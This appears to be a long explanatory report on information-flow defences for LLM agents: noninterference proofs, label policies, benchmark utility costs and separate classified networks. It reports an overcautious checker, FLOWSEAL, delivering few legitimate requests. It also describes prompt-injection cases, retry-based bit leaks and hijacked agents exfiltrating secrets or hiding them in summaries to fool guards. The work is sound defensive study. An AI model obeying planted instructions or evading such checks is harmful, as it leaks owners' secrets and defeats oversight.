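Models give random replies, so the theorem has to compare probabilities rather than single results. Suppose an observer is allowed to see some labels but not others. Let μ(q) and ν(q) be the probabilities that the program finishes with visible result q under two different sets of secrets. The strictest rule would require μ(q) = ν(q) for every q.

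Garby and colleagues proved a slightly weaker rule called termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference. "Termination-insensitive" means that secrets may affect whether the program finishes but nothing else that the observer can see. A program that the interpreter stops for breaking a label rule counts as not finishing. Formally, there must be a third set of probabilities ω, adding up to at most 1, such that

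μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q) for every visible result q.

Suppose a program answers yes or no with probability 0.5 each for one secret. For another secret, it answers yes with probability 0.5 and no with probability 0.3, and fails to finish with probability 0.2. The rule permits this program because an ω of 0.5 for each answer covers both cases and adds up to 1. The two cases would be identical if the runs that fail to finish answered no instead. Now suppose the program always finishes, but answers yes with probability 0.9 for one secret and no with probability 0.9 for the other. The rule forbids this program because ω would have to be at least 0.9 for each answer, which adds up to 1.8.

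The amount an observer can learn depends on how often the program fails to finish. Garby and colleagues proved that

½ Σ |μ(q) − ν(q)| ≤ ½ (probability of not finishing under μ + probability of not finishing under ν).

In the permitted example both sides equal 0.1. If a program always finishes, the right side is zero and the two sets of probabilities must be identical.

The proof takes ω to be the probabilities given by an imaginary version of the interpreter, which skips any computation as soon as it depends on data the observer may not see and uses a dummy value instead. The secrets can't affect this version, so its probabilities are the same for both sets. It also never gets stuck in the parts it skips, so it produces each visible result at least as often as the real interpreter does.

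Garby and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify proofs. They also wrote the interpreter in Lean and proved that its results have the probabilities that the mathematical model assigns. This avoids a common gap between a theorem about a design and the software that people run. The proof assumes that each reply depends only on the current conversation and fresh randomness, so the theorem would not cover a model service that kept hidden state between requests.

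### Two leaks in CaMeL

CaMeL has no comparable theorem, and Garby and colleagues found two ways in which secrets can escape its tracking.

One leak comes from branches that the program doesn't take. CaMeL tightens a variable's label only when a branch writes to the variable. For example, a clerk might have to cross out a line on a form if an employee's salary is below a threshold, and stamp the form "confidential" only after writing on it. If the salary is above the threshold, the clerk writes nothing and the form gets no stamp, but anyone who sees the intact line can infer that the salary is high. J. S. Fenton described this problem for ordinary programs in 1974.

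A checker can avoid the problem by reading every branch before the program starts, as in the SPA system of Girrens and Wang. LLMbda can't do this, because a model may write code during the run. Its interpreter instead stops the program when a branch that depends on a secret would change a public conversation. The stop can reveal one bit, since the program would have continued if the secret had been different. Termination-insensitive noninterference allows this kind of leak.

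The other leak comes from the ordinary program around CaMeL's interpreter, which retries failed attempts. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each failure may reveal one bit of it. Most information-flow systems accept a leak of one bit per run. But CaMeL doesn't carry labels over from one attempt to the next, so repeated attempts could reveal the whole secret one bit at a time. According to Garby and colleagues, CaMeL's developers know about the problem and censor the error messages that return to the model, which limits the leak but gives no formal guarantee.

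*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), which proposes changes to CaMeL for business use, warns that a program's errors and the number of times a loop runs can reveal secrets. It recommends that when the number of runs depends on confidential data, CaMeL should block calls that change anything outside the program or ask the user to confirm them.

Garby and colleagues' agent tests its code on invented data until the code works, and only then runs it on real data, so its retries can't depend on real secrets. But the theorem covers only a single run. If an administrator set up an ordinary scheduler to restart the agent after every failure, the restarts could depend on real secrets and leak information about them.

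### Overriding a trust label

Agents sometimes need to treat untrusted data as trusted. In an example from Garby and colleagues, a quarantined model reads a stranger's email and assigns it to one of a few categories. The agent is meant to use the category as the subject line of its reply, but the email tool accepts only trusted subject lines. The programmer can mark the category as trusted with a command called "endorse". With n possible categories, the stranger controls at most log₂ n bits of the subject line.

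This override breaks noninterference for trust, because untrusted data now influences something marked as trusted. It could also have opened a way for secrets to escape. The "insulated" version of the theorem shows that it doesn't. It treats each label as a pair of separate parts, one for trust and one for secrecy. When the program endorses a value, the new label is

label of the current point in the program ⊕ (chosen trust, original secrecy),

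where ⊕ is Denning's least upper bound. Endorsing a secret email can make it trusted but can't make it public. Garby and colleagues proved that secrets remain protected, in the termination-insensitive sense, even if an attacker chooses all the untrusted inputs and the program endorses every one of them.

The formula also limits which code can benefit from the override. Code that a model wrote after reading a stranger's text runs under an untrusted label, and ⊕ adds that label back to anything the code endorses. Hostile code therefore gains nothing from the override unless an earlier endorsement had already marked the stranger's text as trusted. Garby and colleagues suggest a wrapper that refuses to endorse the same data twice, but they have not yet defined or proved what it guarantees.

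The insulated theorem covers only the protection of secrets. An agent that endorses the account number on a forged invoice can still send money to a thief without contradicting the theorem.

### Proofs that allow deliberate releases

Plain noninterference forbids an agent from releasing a secret even when its owner wants it to. Kravchenko and colleagues therefore proved instead that whenever APPA allows a call that would otherwise break its release policy, its log contains an explicit approval for that exact call. The approval must fall within limits the organisation set in advance, and a hijacked model can't forge it or change the call afterwards.

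Kravchenko and colleagues say that the theorem does not establish general noninterference. It shows that somebody with authority approved each exception, but not that the approval was wise. APPA also lets an organisation appoint a language model as the approver, and a model can be fooled. If that happened, the theorem would still hold, and the log would contain the mistaken approval.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) goes further and makes a model's judgement part of a theorem about confidentiality. Before any action writes data, a separate model compares the proposed output with the protected records and is supposed to approve it only if it is unrelated to them in meaning. The proof follows from the fact that nothing can bypass this check. However, the theorem assumes that the model can reliably recognise a paraphrased or disguised secret, which is an empirical question.

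### What the proofs assume

All these proofs rely on correct labels. Costa and colleagues assume that labels come with the data or that the system can infer them. LLMbda treats anything without a label as public and trusted, so if someone forgets to mark a customer list as secret, the agent can publish it and the theorem still holds. To avoid this, APPA treats unlabelled data as unknown, but one of its theorems assumes that the tool which later assigns the label is at least as strict as a careful person would be.

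Labels also have to last as long as the data does. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that FIDES discards its labels at the end of each run, so a secret saved in the agent's long-term memory would be retrieved later without its label. *MemLineage*, like SPA, stores the label with the saved data.

The proofs also assume that tools behave as described. FIDES needs a list of the data each tool may read and the data it may change. If a search tool reads a confidential folder missing from its list, the results get too permissive a label. Kravchenko and colleagues exclude badly built external tools from their guarantees. Girrens and Wang warn that when developers write a separate policy for each tool, the guarantee depends on every policy being correct and complete.

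In LLMbda, tool developers must label incoming data and check labels wherever data leaves the system. The calculus models all tools and data as part of the program, which Garby and colleagues list as a limitation because real tools exchange data with outside systems. The banking tools in their tests were simulations written in the calculus.

Another assumption is that the attacker hasn't taken over the software that runs the agent, which can be a lot of software. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system for running agents that checks permissions and information flow before every protected action. Zhang's list of components that must be trusted includes the Python interpreter, the database, the operating system and the person who approves requests, as well as the graphical interface and all its dependencies if the user turns it on. A tool server on the same machine may have the full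 rights of the user's account, so it could read a file without going through the agent's policy engine. Zhang cautions that a denial shows only that the system blocked that particular request.

LLMbda requires trust in less software because its proof covers the interpreter, but the proof does not cover the code that sends requests to the model over the network. Barthe points out that a security proof about a program may also fail to hold once the program is compiled. A compiler, which translates a program into machine instructions, can preserve the program's results and still break its security, so some researchers prove separately that a compiler preserves noninterference.

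The last assumption is about what the attacker can see. Costa and colleagues assume that attackers can't read the messages between the agent and the model, so a company that uses an outside model service has to trust that service with its secrets. The LLMbda theorem applies to what an observer can see at the end of a run, but an outsider who receives an agent's emails one by one may also notice their order and where they stop, which the final result may not show.

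Researchers can add to what the observer in a model sees. Cryptographers, for example, worry that a program's running time will reveal a secret key. Barthe describes models in which the observer learns the outcome of every branch and the address of every memory access, since both affect running time. A program that satisfies noninterference in such a model doesn't leak the key through those signals. The FIDES model leaves out timing and the length of network packets, so its guarantee doesn't cover leaks through either.

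## How much useful work do agents still do under these controls?

Label policies stop nearly all the scripted attacks researchers have tried on them, but they also stop legitimate work, because many ordinary tasks require an agent to act on something a stranger wrote. In published tests, agents under these policies fail between a few percent and almost half of the tasks they could otherwise complete. Much of the difference depends on who or what may let a blocked action through.

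### The AgentDojo benchmark

Most of these tests use AgentDojo, a benchmark that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank account and the chat program Slack, and contains 97 user tasks, such as making a reservation or paying a bill. Each attack plants instructions in data that the agent will read, with a goal such as sending money to a thief. The benchmark pairs each user task with every attack in the same setting, which gives 949 combinations in the version that Girrens and Wang used. Ordinary code then checks whether the agent completed the user's task (its utility) and whether it carried out the attacker's goal.

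Most teams choose an attack that assumes the attacker knows the agent's tools. Its wording follows a template and doesn't adapt to the defence. AgentDojo has no security labels, so each team writes its own labels and policies, and scores are only roughly comparable between teams.

### FIDES in 2025

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in May 2025 with GPT-4o and o1, two OpenAI models that newer ones have since overtaken. With GPT-4o and no policies, a basic agent carried out 152 injected tasks and FIDES carried out 21. FIDES still carried out some because its planner could open hidden variables and follow the instructions inside. With policies on, no injection succeeded against either agent.

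The count of zero successful attacks against FIDES depends on a manual check. AgentDojo's code counted three successes, which the researchers discounted. They found that the benchmark sometimes scored an attack as successful when the policy had blocked the call, or when the policy allowed the action, as with a Slack message with no link or confidential data. The zero therefore means that no attack broke the policy, but attackers could still cause actions that the policy allowed.

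The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking.

| Setting | Basic agent, no policies | Basic agent, policies on | FIDES, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Simple average | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completes 8 percent more tasks than the basic agent with policies on. Its completion rate is still about 34 percentage points below that of an unprotected agent. FIDES does not lead on travel tasks because most travel tools may run in an untrusted conversation, so hiding data gained nothing, and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables that held the hidden data. Using the stronger o1 raised FIDES's travel score from 41 to 68 percent, and its average lead over the basic agent with policies on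 to 16 percent.

A better model can't complete every task under these controls. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the trusted-action policy forbids. Other failures were avoidable. In one Slack task, the agent fetched a list of channels it didn't need, and the list made its conversation untrusted. Occasionally the agent finished a task that should have been impossible. When asked to change a password if any transaction looked suspicious, for example, it judged by the trusted amounts and never opened the untrusted descriptions.

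### Later tests

Agents using newer models still complete fewer tasks under these controls. In August 2026, Girrens and Wang tested SPA on all of AgentDojo with GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model. Turning on the label checks cut completed tasks from 53.0 to 29.0 percent. The checker rejected about 53 percent of runs before any tool ran, usually because the plan passed untrusted tool output to a tool that required trusted input.

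SPA writes its whole plan before reading anything, so the label checks had few attacks left to stop. Without labels, only 4 of the 949 attacks succeeded, and with labels none did. The labels reduced SPA's usefulness by nearly half, but this test understates their value. AgentDojo's attacks mostly plant instructions, which a fixed plan ignores anyway, and SPA's labels also guard against false data such as a forged account number. Girrens and Wang say that the attack is a weak test of data that stays in an agent's memory until a later request. In their multi-request version of the benchmark, the label checks cut utility from 62.5 to 35.3 percent.

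Garby and colleagues ran LLMbda's agent on the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, Qwen3.7-plus and MiMo-v2.5. They paired 16 tasks with 9 attacks and ran each pair three times per model, for a total of 1,296 attacked runs. Attacks succeeded in two runs, both with GPT-5.2 on the same pair. The user had asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent's plan had endorsed the file (marked it as trusted) before the agent read it.

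The agent did what the user asked. A genuine bill and a forged one arrive in the same untrusted file, so a label based on the source can't separate them. An agent that can't endorse untrusted data resists this attack, but it can't pay the genuine bill either. When Garby and colleagues removed the power to endorse, the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 75.0 to 62.5 percent with Qwen and from 64.6 to 54.2 percent with MiMo.

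Garby and colleagues also reran CaMeL on the same tasks. With GPT-5.2, it completed 32 of 48 runs with its policies off and 18 with them on. With MiMo, completed runs fell from 34 to 18. The policies blocked every attack in the runs that finished. With only 16 tasks, the 95 percent margin of error on CaMeL's 37.5 percent completion rate with policies on is almost 27 points either way, but Garby and colleagues cite a similar drop for TypeGuard, a system that enforces comparable rules through a programming language's type system. TypeGuard went from completing 15 of 21 Slack tasks to 8 when its developers turned its policies on.

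All four successful attacks on SPA without labels involved one banking task, which tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. When CaMeL ran without policies, its planner handled the same task by writing a small program that turned each instruction in the file into a tool call, which gave whoever wrote the file control of the agent.

Kravchenko and colleagues found much better utility with APPA in 2026. They left out AgentDojo because current frontier models resist its attacks without any defence, and because its tasks end too soon to show whether an agent can keep working after reading risky content. Instead, they used AgentThreatBench, a public set of 24 tasks, and Bench-Corp, which has 20 longer office scenarios. They ran 6,600 episodes with several agent configurations and three models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash). In half the conditions,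 the prompt encouraged the agent to follow instructions embedded in the data, which approximates a model that an attacker has already compromised.

APPA was fully switched on in 1,320 of the episodes, and no attack succeeded in any of them.

| Test of APPA | Tasks completed with APPA | Successful attacks with APPA | Successful attacks on unguarded controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentThreatBench | 64.2–76.7% | 0 of 720 | 40.0–69.2% |
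| Bench-Corp | 87–91% | 0 of 600 | 30.0–39.5% |

The unguarded agents completed 90.0 to 92.5 percent of tasks on Bench-Corp, so protection reduced task completion very little. The gain came from the ways APPA gives agents to get past a block. With Luna, utility fell to 35.0 percent without the reports listing which permitted steps would clear a block, and to 56.5 percent without disposable branches. The policies also fitted the scenarios closely, down to exact recipients and the order of approvals, and a company would have to write equally precise rules for its own work. Kravchenko and colleagues also ran versions of FIDES, which did far worse on Bench-Corp, but their FIDES policies left out many of the rules being tested, so the comparison is weak evidence about FIDES itself.

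### Asking a person

The simplest way to allow an exception is to ask the user. Many products already ask before every consequential action, but people who see constant requests start to approve them without reading, which security researchers call confirmation fatigue.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that fatigue makes the usual comparison unfair to labels. Researchers compare a labelled agent working alone with an undefended agent that, in a real product, would stop repeatedly for permission. An agent with labels needs to ask only when a call breaks the policy. Kolluri and colleagues therefore measure

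TCR@k = (tasks completed with at most k approvals) / (all tasks),

where TCR stands for task completion rate. TCR@0 is the share of tasks that an agent finishes without asking anyone.

Prudentia is a version of FIDES whose planner can see the labels and policies. The planner in ordinary FIDES doesn't know the rules and discovers them by breaking them. Prudentia's planner must explain why it needs to open a hidden variable and list the tool calls it will make afterwards. It can also ask the user to endorse the data once. In an example from Prudentia's developers, an email contains a to-do list of ten items, each requiring a consequential action. An agent that reads the email directly must ask for approval ten times, while Prudentia can ask once whether the email is trustworthy.

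These are the AgentDojo results with GPT-5, averaged over five repetitions:

| Agent | Completed with no approvals | Completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals needed over all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, asks before every consequential call | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Basic with labels | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

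Prudentia finished about as many tasks with no approvals as the basic agent did with unlimited approvals. The improvement depends on a capable model. With GPT-4o, Prudentia completed fewer tasks without approvals than FIDES (42.5 against 50.3 percent) and needed three times as many approvals. It also cost about twice as much to run as FIDES, though only a few US cents per task.

Prudentia needed no approvals on WASP, a benchmark with imitation GitLab and Reddit websites, and no attack succeeded. Attackers diverted the basic agent in 14.6 to 61.1 percent of cases, depending on the model and the site. However, the user's tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent never had to read the hidden text.

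Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals in runs without attacks and assumed that the user would grant each one. They didn't measure whether people judge requests better when they see fewer of them, which is the main reason to want fewer. A wrong endorsement can also do more harm than wrongly approving one tool call, which permits one bad action. If a user wrongly endorses an email, its hidden instructions enter a conversation that the policy engine still treats as trusted.

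Prudentia leaves out a similar one-time permission for secrets, because whether it is right to release a private fact depends on who will receive it and why. Instead, it prompts the user about each message. Declassification is difficult in practice because the user has to see the actual text and recipient and notice anything in the text that shouldn't be there.

### Letting another model decide

FLOWSEAL, the system in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, gives that judgement to a separate language model. FLOWSEAL addresses a different danger from prompt injection. An outsider talks to someone's personal agent and persuades it to disclose private facts through requests that look like ordinary work, such as filling in its part of a shared document. In another published attack, the outsider asks the agent to delete the false entries from a list. The remaining entries are true, so the agent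 has confirmed private facts without writing any.

The researchers first tested defences that rely on instructions to the agent. One instruction was to check the requester's identity and get the owner's consent before sharing anything. With this defence, the agent had leaked at most 3.0 percent of sensitive items under earlier attacks, but it leaked between 43.8 and 75.6 percent under three new ones. The agent often didn't recognise that it was being asked for information, so it never started the checks.

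In FLOWSEAL, ordinary code intercepts every call that writes or shares something. If the agent has read protected records and the owner hasn't cleared the recipient, the code sends the records and the proposed output to a checker, which returns only "safe" or "blocked". Across eight attacks, FLOWSEAL leaked between 0 and 3.3 percent of sensitive items. It completed 72.4 percent of harmless tasks, while the best instruction-based defence completed 75.9 percent. In a smaller test on real Gmail and Notion accounts, the list attack obtained 34.7 percent of the items from an agent with an advisory privacy checker and none from an agent with FLOWSEAL.

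The checker is also a language model and can make mistakes, but the researchers argue that it works under better conditions than the agent because it doesn't see the attacker's conversation, it answers one narrow question, and the agent can't skip it. Their tests support part of this argument. Replacing the agent's model changed the leak rate under the shared-document attack only slightly, from 0.5 percent to 1.9 or 0.6 percent, so the protection doesn't depend on the agent recognising the danger.

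Replacing the checker with a fixed answer shows how much depends on its judgement:

| Checker, under the shared-document attack | Items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Working normally | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Always answers "blocked" | 1.3% | 0% |
| Always answers "safe" | 24.9% | 79.4% |

The middle row is close to a plain label policy, which blocks anything derived from a secret. Agents completed nothing under it because every recipient in the test was unknown and the owners ignored requests for permission. Nearly all of the useful work therefore depends on the checker, and any leak it misses gets out.

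The checker is also not fully isolated, because it reads text that the agent wrote in response to the attacker's messages, though not the messages themselves. The researchers say that it sometimes misses paraphrased secrets, and that an attacker might spread one fact over several messages that each look harmless. They designed their new attacks to defeat instructions given to the agent, not to fool the checker. They also exclude prompt injection because, they say, newer models resist it better. But a hijacked agent could choose the wording that the checker sees, which is the worst case that information-flow control is meant to survive. FLOWSEAL shows that an attacker can't avoid the checker, but not that the checker will judge correctly when someone tries to deceive it.

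FLOWSEAL can also be too cautious. In a separate test, the requests for private data were legitimate and the owner was ready to consent. FLOWSEAL delivered 32.7 percent of the items, while four of the instruction-based and filtering defences delivered between 61.0 and 85.6 percent. The agent asked the owner for consent less often than it should have. The 72.4 percent utility figure doesn't reflect this problem, because the tasks used to measure it never required private data.

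### Sending only what the task needs

An agent can also reduce the need for exceptions by sending less. *MNC* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) considers systems of several agents, whose internal messages can leak private facts even if the final answer is harmless. For example, a coordinator arranging a meeting needs to know which time slot is free, but not that a medical appointment rules out the others. In MNC (minimum-necessary communication), the developer supplies a set of possible messages, from a full explanation to a bare confirmation. The system discards those that wouldn't let the recipient do its job and sends the least risky of the rest. Each message carries rules on who may forward or store it, and for how long.

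One version of MNC also has a cumulative budget. If ΔRⱼ is the amount by which message j raises the estimated risk, the messages sent so far must satisfy

ΔR₁ + ΔR₂ + … + ΔRₜ ≤ B.

When no message fits the budget, the system passes the private part of the work to a trusted service, asks the user or gives up. Xu and colleagues ran 600 office-coordination episodes at each budget, using three small open models with seven or eight billion parameters. They measured leakage as how much more accurately the best of five automated attackers guessed the private fact from the internal messages than from the public result alone.

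| Budget B | Tasks completed | Extra accuracy of the best attacker | Episodes abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42.1% | 1.2 points | 24.6% |
| 0.2 | 49.2% | 2.1 points | 17.1% |
| 0.5 | 54.8% | 3.5 points | 9.4% |
| 1.0 | 56.7% | 4.8 points | 5.2% |
| 2.0 | 56.5% | 6.2 points | 4.7% |

Raising the budget from 0.1 to 1.0 increases both task completion and leakage. Raising it further increases only leakage. Sharing everything was worse on both counts, with agents completing 37.3 percent of tasks and the attacker gaining 32.6 points of accuracy, so much of the private detail did not help with these tasks.

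Some work depends on private detail. On 400 cases chosen to include such work, agents that shared everything completed 86.5 percent of tasks but exposed forbidden information in 58.4 percent of cases. With MNC and no budget, they completed 68.4 percent and exposed forbidden information in 4.2 percent. With MNC, a budget and a trusted service to do the private part of the work, they completed 80.4 percent and exposed forbidden information in 1.6 percent, but the organisation then has to protect that service.

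The budget limits a risk score rather than a number of bits. Xu and colleagues allow either fixed rules or a trained model to produce the score, and they adjusted it on sample cases before the test. If a revealing message is scored as harmless, the system can leak the secret while staying within budget.

### What zero successful attacks can show

Zero successful attacks is weak evidence for a defence unless the same attacks work on an unprotected agent. They did in the tests of FIDES, where the basic agent with GPT-4o fell for 152 injections, and in those of APPA. A zero on AgentDojo with a current frontier model might not meet this condition, because the model may have ignored the attacks by itself. The agent's design can also block attacks without the labels. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of their 144 pairs of task and attack, the attacker needed an action that would never appear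 in the plan for the user's task, so only the other 47 tested the labels.

Sample size sets another limit. If n independent attacks all fail, the highest success rate that remains plausible at the 95 percent level is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For APPA's 1,320 episodes, this gives a limit of about 0.2 percent. But the episodes repeat 44 task designs, and Kravchenko and colleagues caution that repetitions are not independent tasks. Counting only the designs raises the limit to about 6.6 percent. Garby and colleagues make a similar adjustment. With two of their models, the agent resisted all 141 attacks in the harder group. Because these attacks came from only 47 pairs, the paper claims only that the resistance rate is between 92.4 and 100 percent.

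Even these limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. A real attacker studies the defence and keeps trying. Kolluri and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Nasr and colleagues attacked defences that rely on training or detection in this way. They broke one combination of two defences every time, and 12 others with similar ease. *AutoDojo* (2026) extends AgentDojo with generated attacks and applies them to ten defences, including CaMeL.

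Attackers who adapt their wording should have less effect on a policy engine, because it decides by labels alone. The evidence for this comes from the design and the proofs, and tests mainly help find mistakes in the code or the labels. An adaptive attacker would target a person who approves requests, a plan that endorses a file or a model that clears messages, because these all depend on the content of the text. The tests described here barely cover such attacks. AgentDojo also checks only whether the agent carried out the attacker's goal, so it would not detect a leak in which an outsider worked out a secret from which messages the agent sent.

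## Does running a separate system for each classification level prevent leaks?

Running a separate system for each classification level prevents the most direct leaks, because it removes the connection that a hijacked agent would use. An agent on an isolated top-secret network can't email a stranger, whatever instructions it follows. Separation doesn't protect information once it has to leave the network, and people usually want to use an agent's answers elsewhere. It also doesn't protect a secret that someone has put on the wrong network.

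### One network, data store and model per level

A classification level is an official grade of sensitivity, such as secret or top secret, and readers need a matching clearance. In the strict arrangement, each level has its own network, data store and copy of the model. Data may move up from a lower level over a one-way link, often an optical cable with a light source at the lower end and only a sensor at the upper end, so the higher system can't send signals back. Data moving down must pass through a guard, a gateway that checks transfers between systems of different levels. This arrangement applies the Bell-LaPadula rules (no reading up, no writing down) to whole systems.

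This is awkward for agents, which usually ask for information when they need it. A web search sends a query out, and a query from a top-secret network could reveal what its analysts are working on. Staff therefore have to copy material up in bulk, or search on the lower network and pass the results up.

*Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026), a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, recommends isolated AI systems for national defence, research laboratories and critical infrastructure, partly because the provider of a cloud model can see everything its customers ask. An agency that runs the model inside its isolated network doesn't have to trust an outside model service with its secrets, whereas FIDES requires that trust. The report also counts prompt injection among the risks of cloud models, but isolation alone doesn't remove that risk, because hidden instructions can arrive in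 any document that staff copy onto the network.

### What a planted document can do

Suppose an intelligence agency copies foreign news articles up to its top-secret network every night. An attacker publishes an article with a hidden instruction to find reports on a certain missile and send them to an outside address. The next day an analyst asks an agent on the top-secret network to summarise the news. The agent reads the article, follows the instruction and collects the missile reports.

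The attack fails when the agent tries to send the data, because the network has no outbound connection. The agent cannot email the data out, or leak it by fetching a web page or loading an image. Of Willison's three conditions for data theft, only external communication is missing. The attacker also cannot tell whether the agent read the article, which makes the attack harder to refine.

The hijacked agent can still do damage inside the network, such as leaving an important report out of the summary or changing or deleting files. Biba's strict integrity policy would have kept the article out, because it bars a trusted system from reading less trustworthy data. Secrecy and integrity conflict here because the secrecy rules let public information flow up to the most secret systems, which are often the ones an organisation most needs to keep free of bad data. An agency that wants both kinds of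 protection still needs trust labels or a quarantined model inside the top-secret network.

The agent could also move secrets between groups at the same level. Intelligence agencies divide top-secret material into compartments, and a cleared analyst may read only those needed for the job. Running separate systems for secret and top-secret material does not enforce these divisions. Finally, the agent could put secrets into a document that staff intend to release, and preventing the leak would then depend entirely on the guard.

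### One shared system with filtered retrieval

The main alternative is a single system that shows each user only what that user is allowed to read. Most such systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a library for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's context, so the model doesn't have to be trained on secret data.

*These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes how this works for intelligence agencies, relying mostly on executives of companies that sell such systems. In one example, an analyst who covers Iraq asks about US warships in the Persian Gulf. The software searches a library limited to documents for the analyst's own tasks, and passes what it finds to a commercial model on secure servers. A question about spies in China gets no useful answer, because neither the library nor the model's training data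 contains the information. Many of these systems delete the questions and answers when the session ends.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares three ways to enforce such limits:

- **Metadata filtering** stores access rules with each passage and applies them during the search. Most databases support it, but a change of policy can mean rewriting the rules on every passage.
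- **Separate stores** keep each class of document apart, so a search can't cross the boundary. This is the strongest option for the most sensitive material, but it duplicates data.
- **Filtering after retrieval** lets the search return everything and removes forbidden passages before the model sees them. It is the easiest to build and insufficient alone, since one failure of the filter exposes the passage to the model.

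The number of separate stores grows quickly if an organisation also wants one for each combination of compartments. Ten compartments allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of permissions. It is more practical to separate the few classification levels physically and filter by compartment within each level.

Some vendors would filter by level as well, instead of running separate systems. Ron Wilcom, an executive at the vendor Clarity Business Solutions, argues in Federal News Network's *Securing AI in federal and defense missions* that separate "bins" of classified data cause duplication and lost context. He considers a single index with strong filtering safer and easier to scale. But he also describes how it could fail if the search retrieves a document above an analyst's clearance and the model summarises it. The analyst never sees the original, so nothing on the screen shows that secret data has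 spilled.

Filtering works best when the database enforces it. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of defences for RAG systems, cites a test by Budigi and Sirigiri in which database enforcement cut leakage between customers sharing a database from 0.2 percent to zero over 1,000 queries. That count alone is weak evidence, because if the queries were independent, zero leaks in 1,000 would be compatible with a true rate of about 0.3 percent, higher than the rate before the change. A better reason to trust database enforcement is that it applies a fixed rule to every query, whereas a learned filter has to classify each passage by its meaning.

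Even a perfect filter controls only which documents reach the model. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that an attacker without high privileges can plant instructions in a low-classification document and steer the model once it retrieves the document. If the user has top-secret clearance, the filter correctly admits both the planted document and the top-secret reports. If the shared system can also send email, the agent meets all three conditions for theft.

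The user may also pass on restricted material without any attack. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) considers an assistant that drafts replies to emails from various senders. The user may have permission to read a passage that the recipient does not, so the access rules must account for everyone involved. FIDES addresses this problem by tracking permitted readers.

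The two designs therefore require trust in different things:

| Question | Shared system with filtered retrieval | Separate system for each level |
|---|---|---|
| What must be right about each document? | The access rules on every passage | The network on which staff put it |
| What keeps secrets from a user without clearance? | The database, the filter and the people who can change them | The lack of a connection, and the guard |
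| What stops a cleared user's hijacked agent from sending secrets out? | Nothing in the filter, so the system needs separate controls on output | The lack of a way down except through guards and people |

### Getting answers out

An isolated agent's answers often have to leave its network. An analyst may read a top-secret summary and then write to a colleague who has only a secret clearance. Bell-LaPadula allows this on the assumption that cleared people will leave out the top-secret information. That is reasonable when the analyst knows which facts came from top-secret reports, but an agent's summary may mix facts from many sources without showing which are sensitive. A hijacked agent could also word its summary to carry information that the analyst doesn't notice.

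Data is easier for a guard to check when it has a fixed form. The guard can check that a ship's position consists of two numbers within set limits and reject anything else, although even permitted numbers can leak some information. Ordinary prose has no such limits, and while a guard can search it for classification markings or forbidden words, a paraphrase of classified material may contain neither. Proving that an edited text reveals nothing classified is much harder than running such a search.

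*Contextual Candour* (2026) points out that documents mix restricted and unrestricted information, so a label on the whole document either blocks harmless parts or risks exposing sensitive ones. Splitting every document into finer pieces isn't feasible across millions of files. The paper instead studies models that see all the information and adjust how much they reveal according to the user's role. This may produce more useful answers, but the model deciding what to reveal has read the secrets, so it is a poor safeguard if an attacker might control it.

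An organisation can have a person review each release, but reviewers can develop confirmation fatigue. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026), which describes Amazon's software for running agents, cites evidence that users approve about 93 percent of the permission requests from the coding agent Claude Code. Reviewers of classified documents have different training and incentives, so their approval rate may be very different, but a large volume of routine requests would put them under similar pressure.

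L3M protects against one related mistake, where an agent changes a file after someone has approved it. When a person approves a build file, which contains the commands for building a program, L3M records a cryptographic fingerprint of the file's exact bytes, and any later edit cancels the approval. A guard could apply the same rule to outgoing documents. This would ensure that the released text is the text the reviewer approved, but not that the reviewer had noticed everything in it.

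### Harmless facts that add up

Facts that are harmless separately can reveal a secret when combined. For example, a naval base's food orders, a change to crew leave and a harbour booking might each be unclassified, but together they could show when a ship will sail. Officials call this the aggregation problem. A NASA rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Compilation* (2013), let officials classify a collection of unclassified items if it revealed a sensitive association that the separate items did not. Specialists disagree about how far such rules should go.

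Label systems have trouble with this because of how they combine labels. Under Denning's rule, anything computed from two public facts has the label

public ⊕ public = public.

If two facts have the same label, the least restrictive label that covers both is that label. Giving the combination a more restrictive label requires an extra rule, and someone has to think of that combination in advance.

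Separate networks don't help if all the information needed to work out a secret starts on the lowest one. An agent there can collect thousands of unclassified records and produce a summary that ought to be secret, without any data crossing a boundary. A guard that examines documents one at a time can also release every piece of a secret. To prevent this, each check would have to account for what the recipient already has, including facts from other sources.

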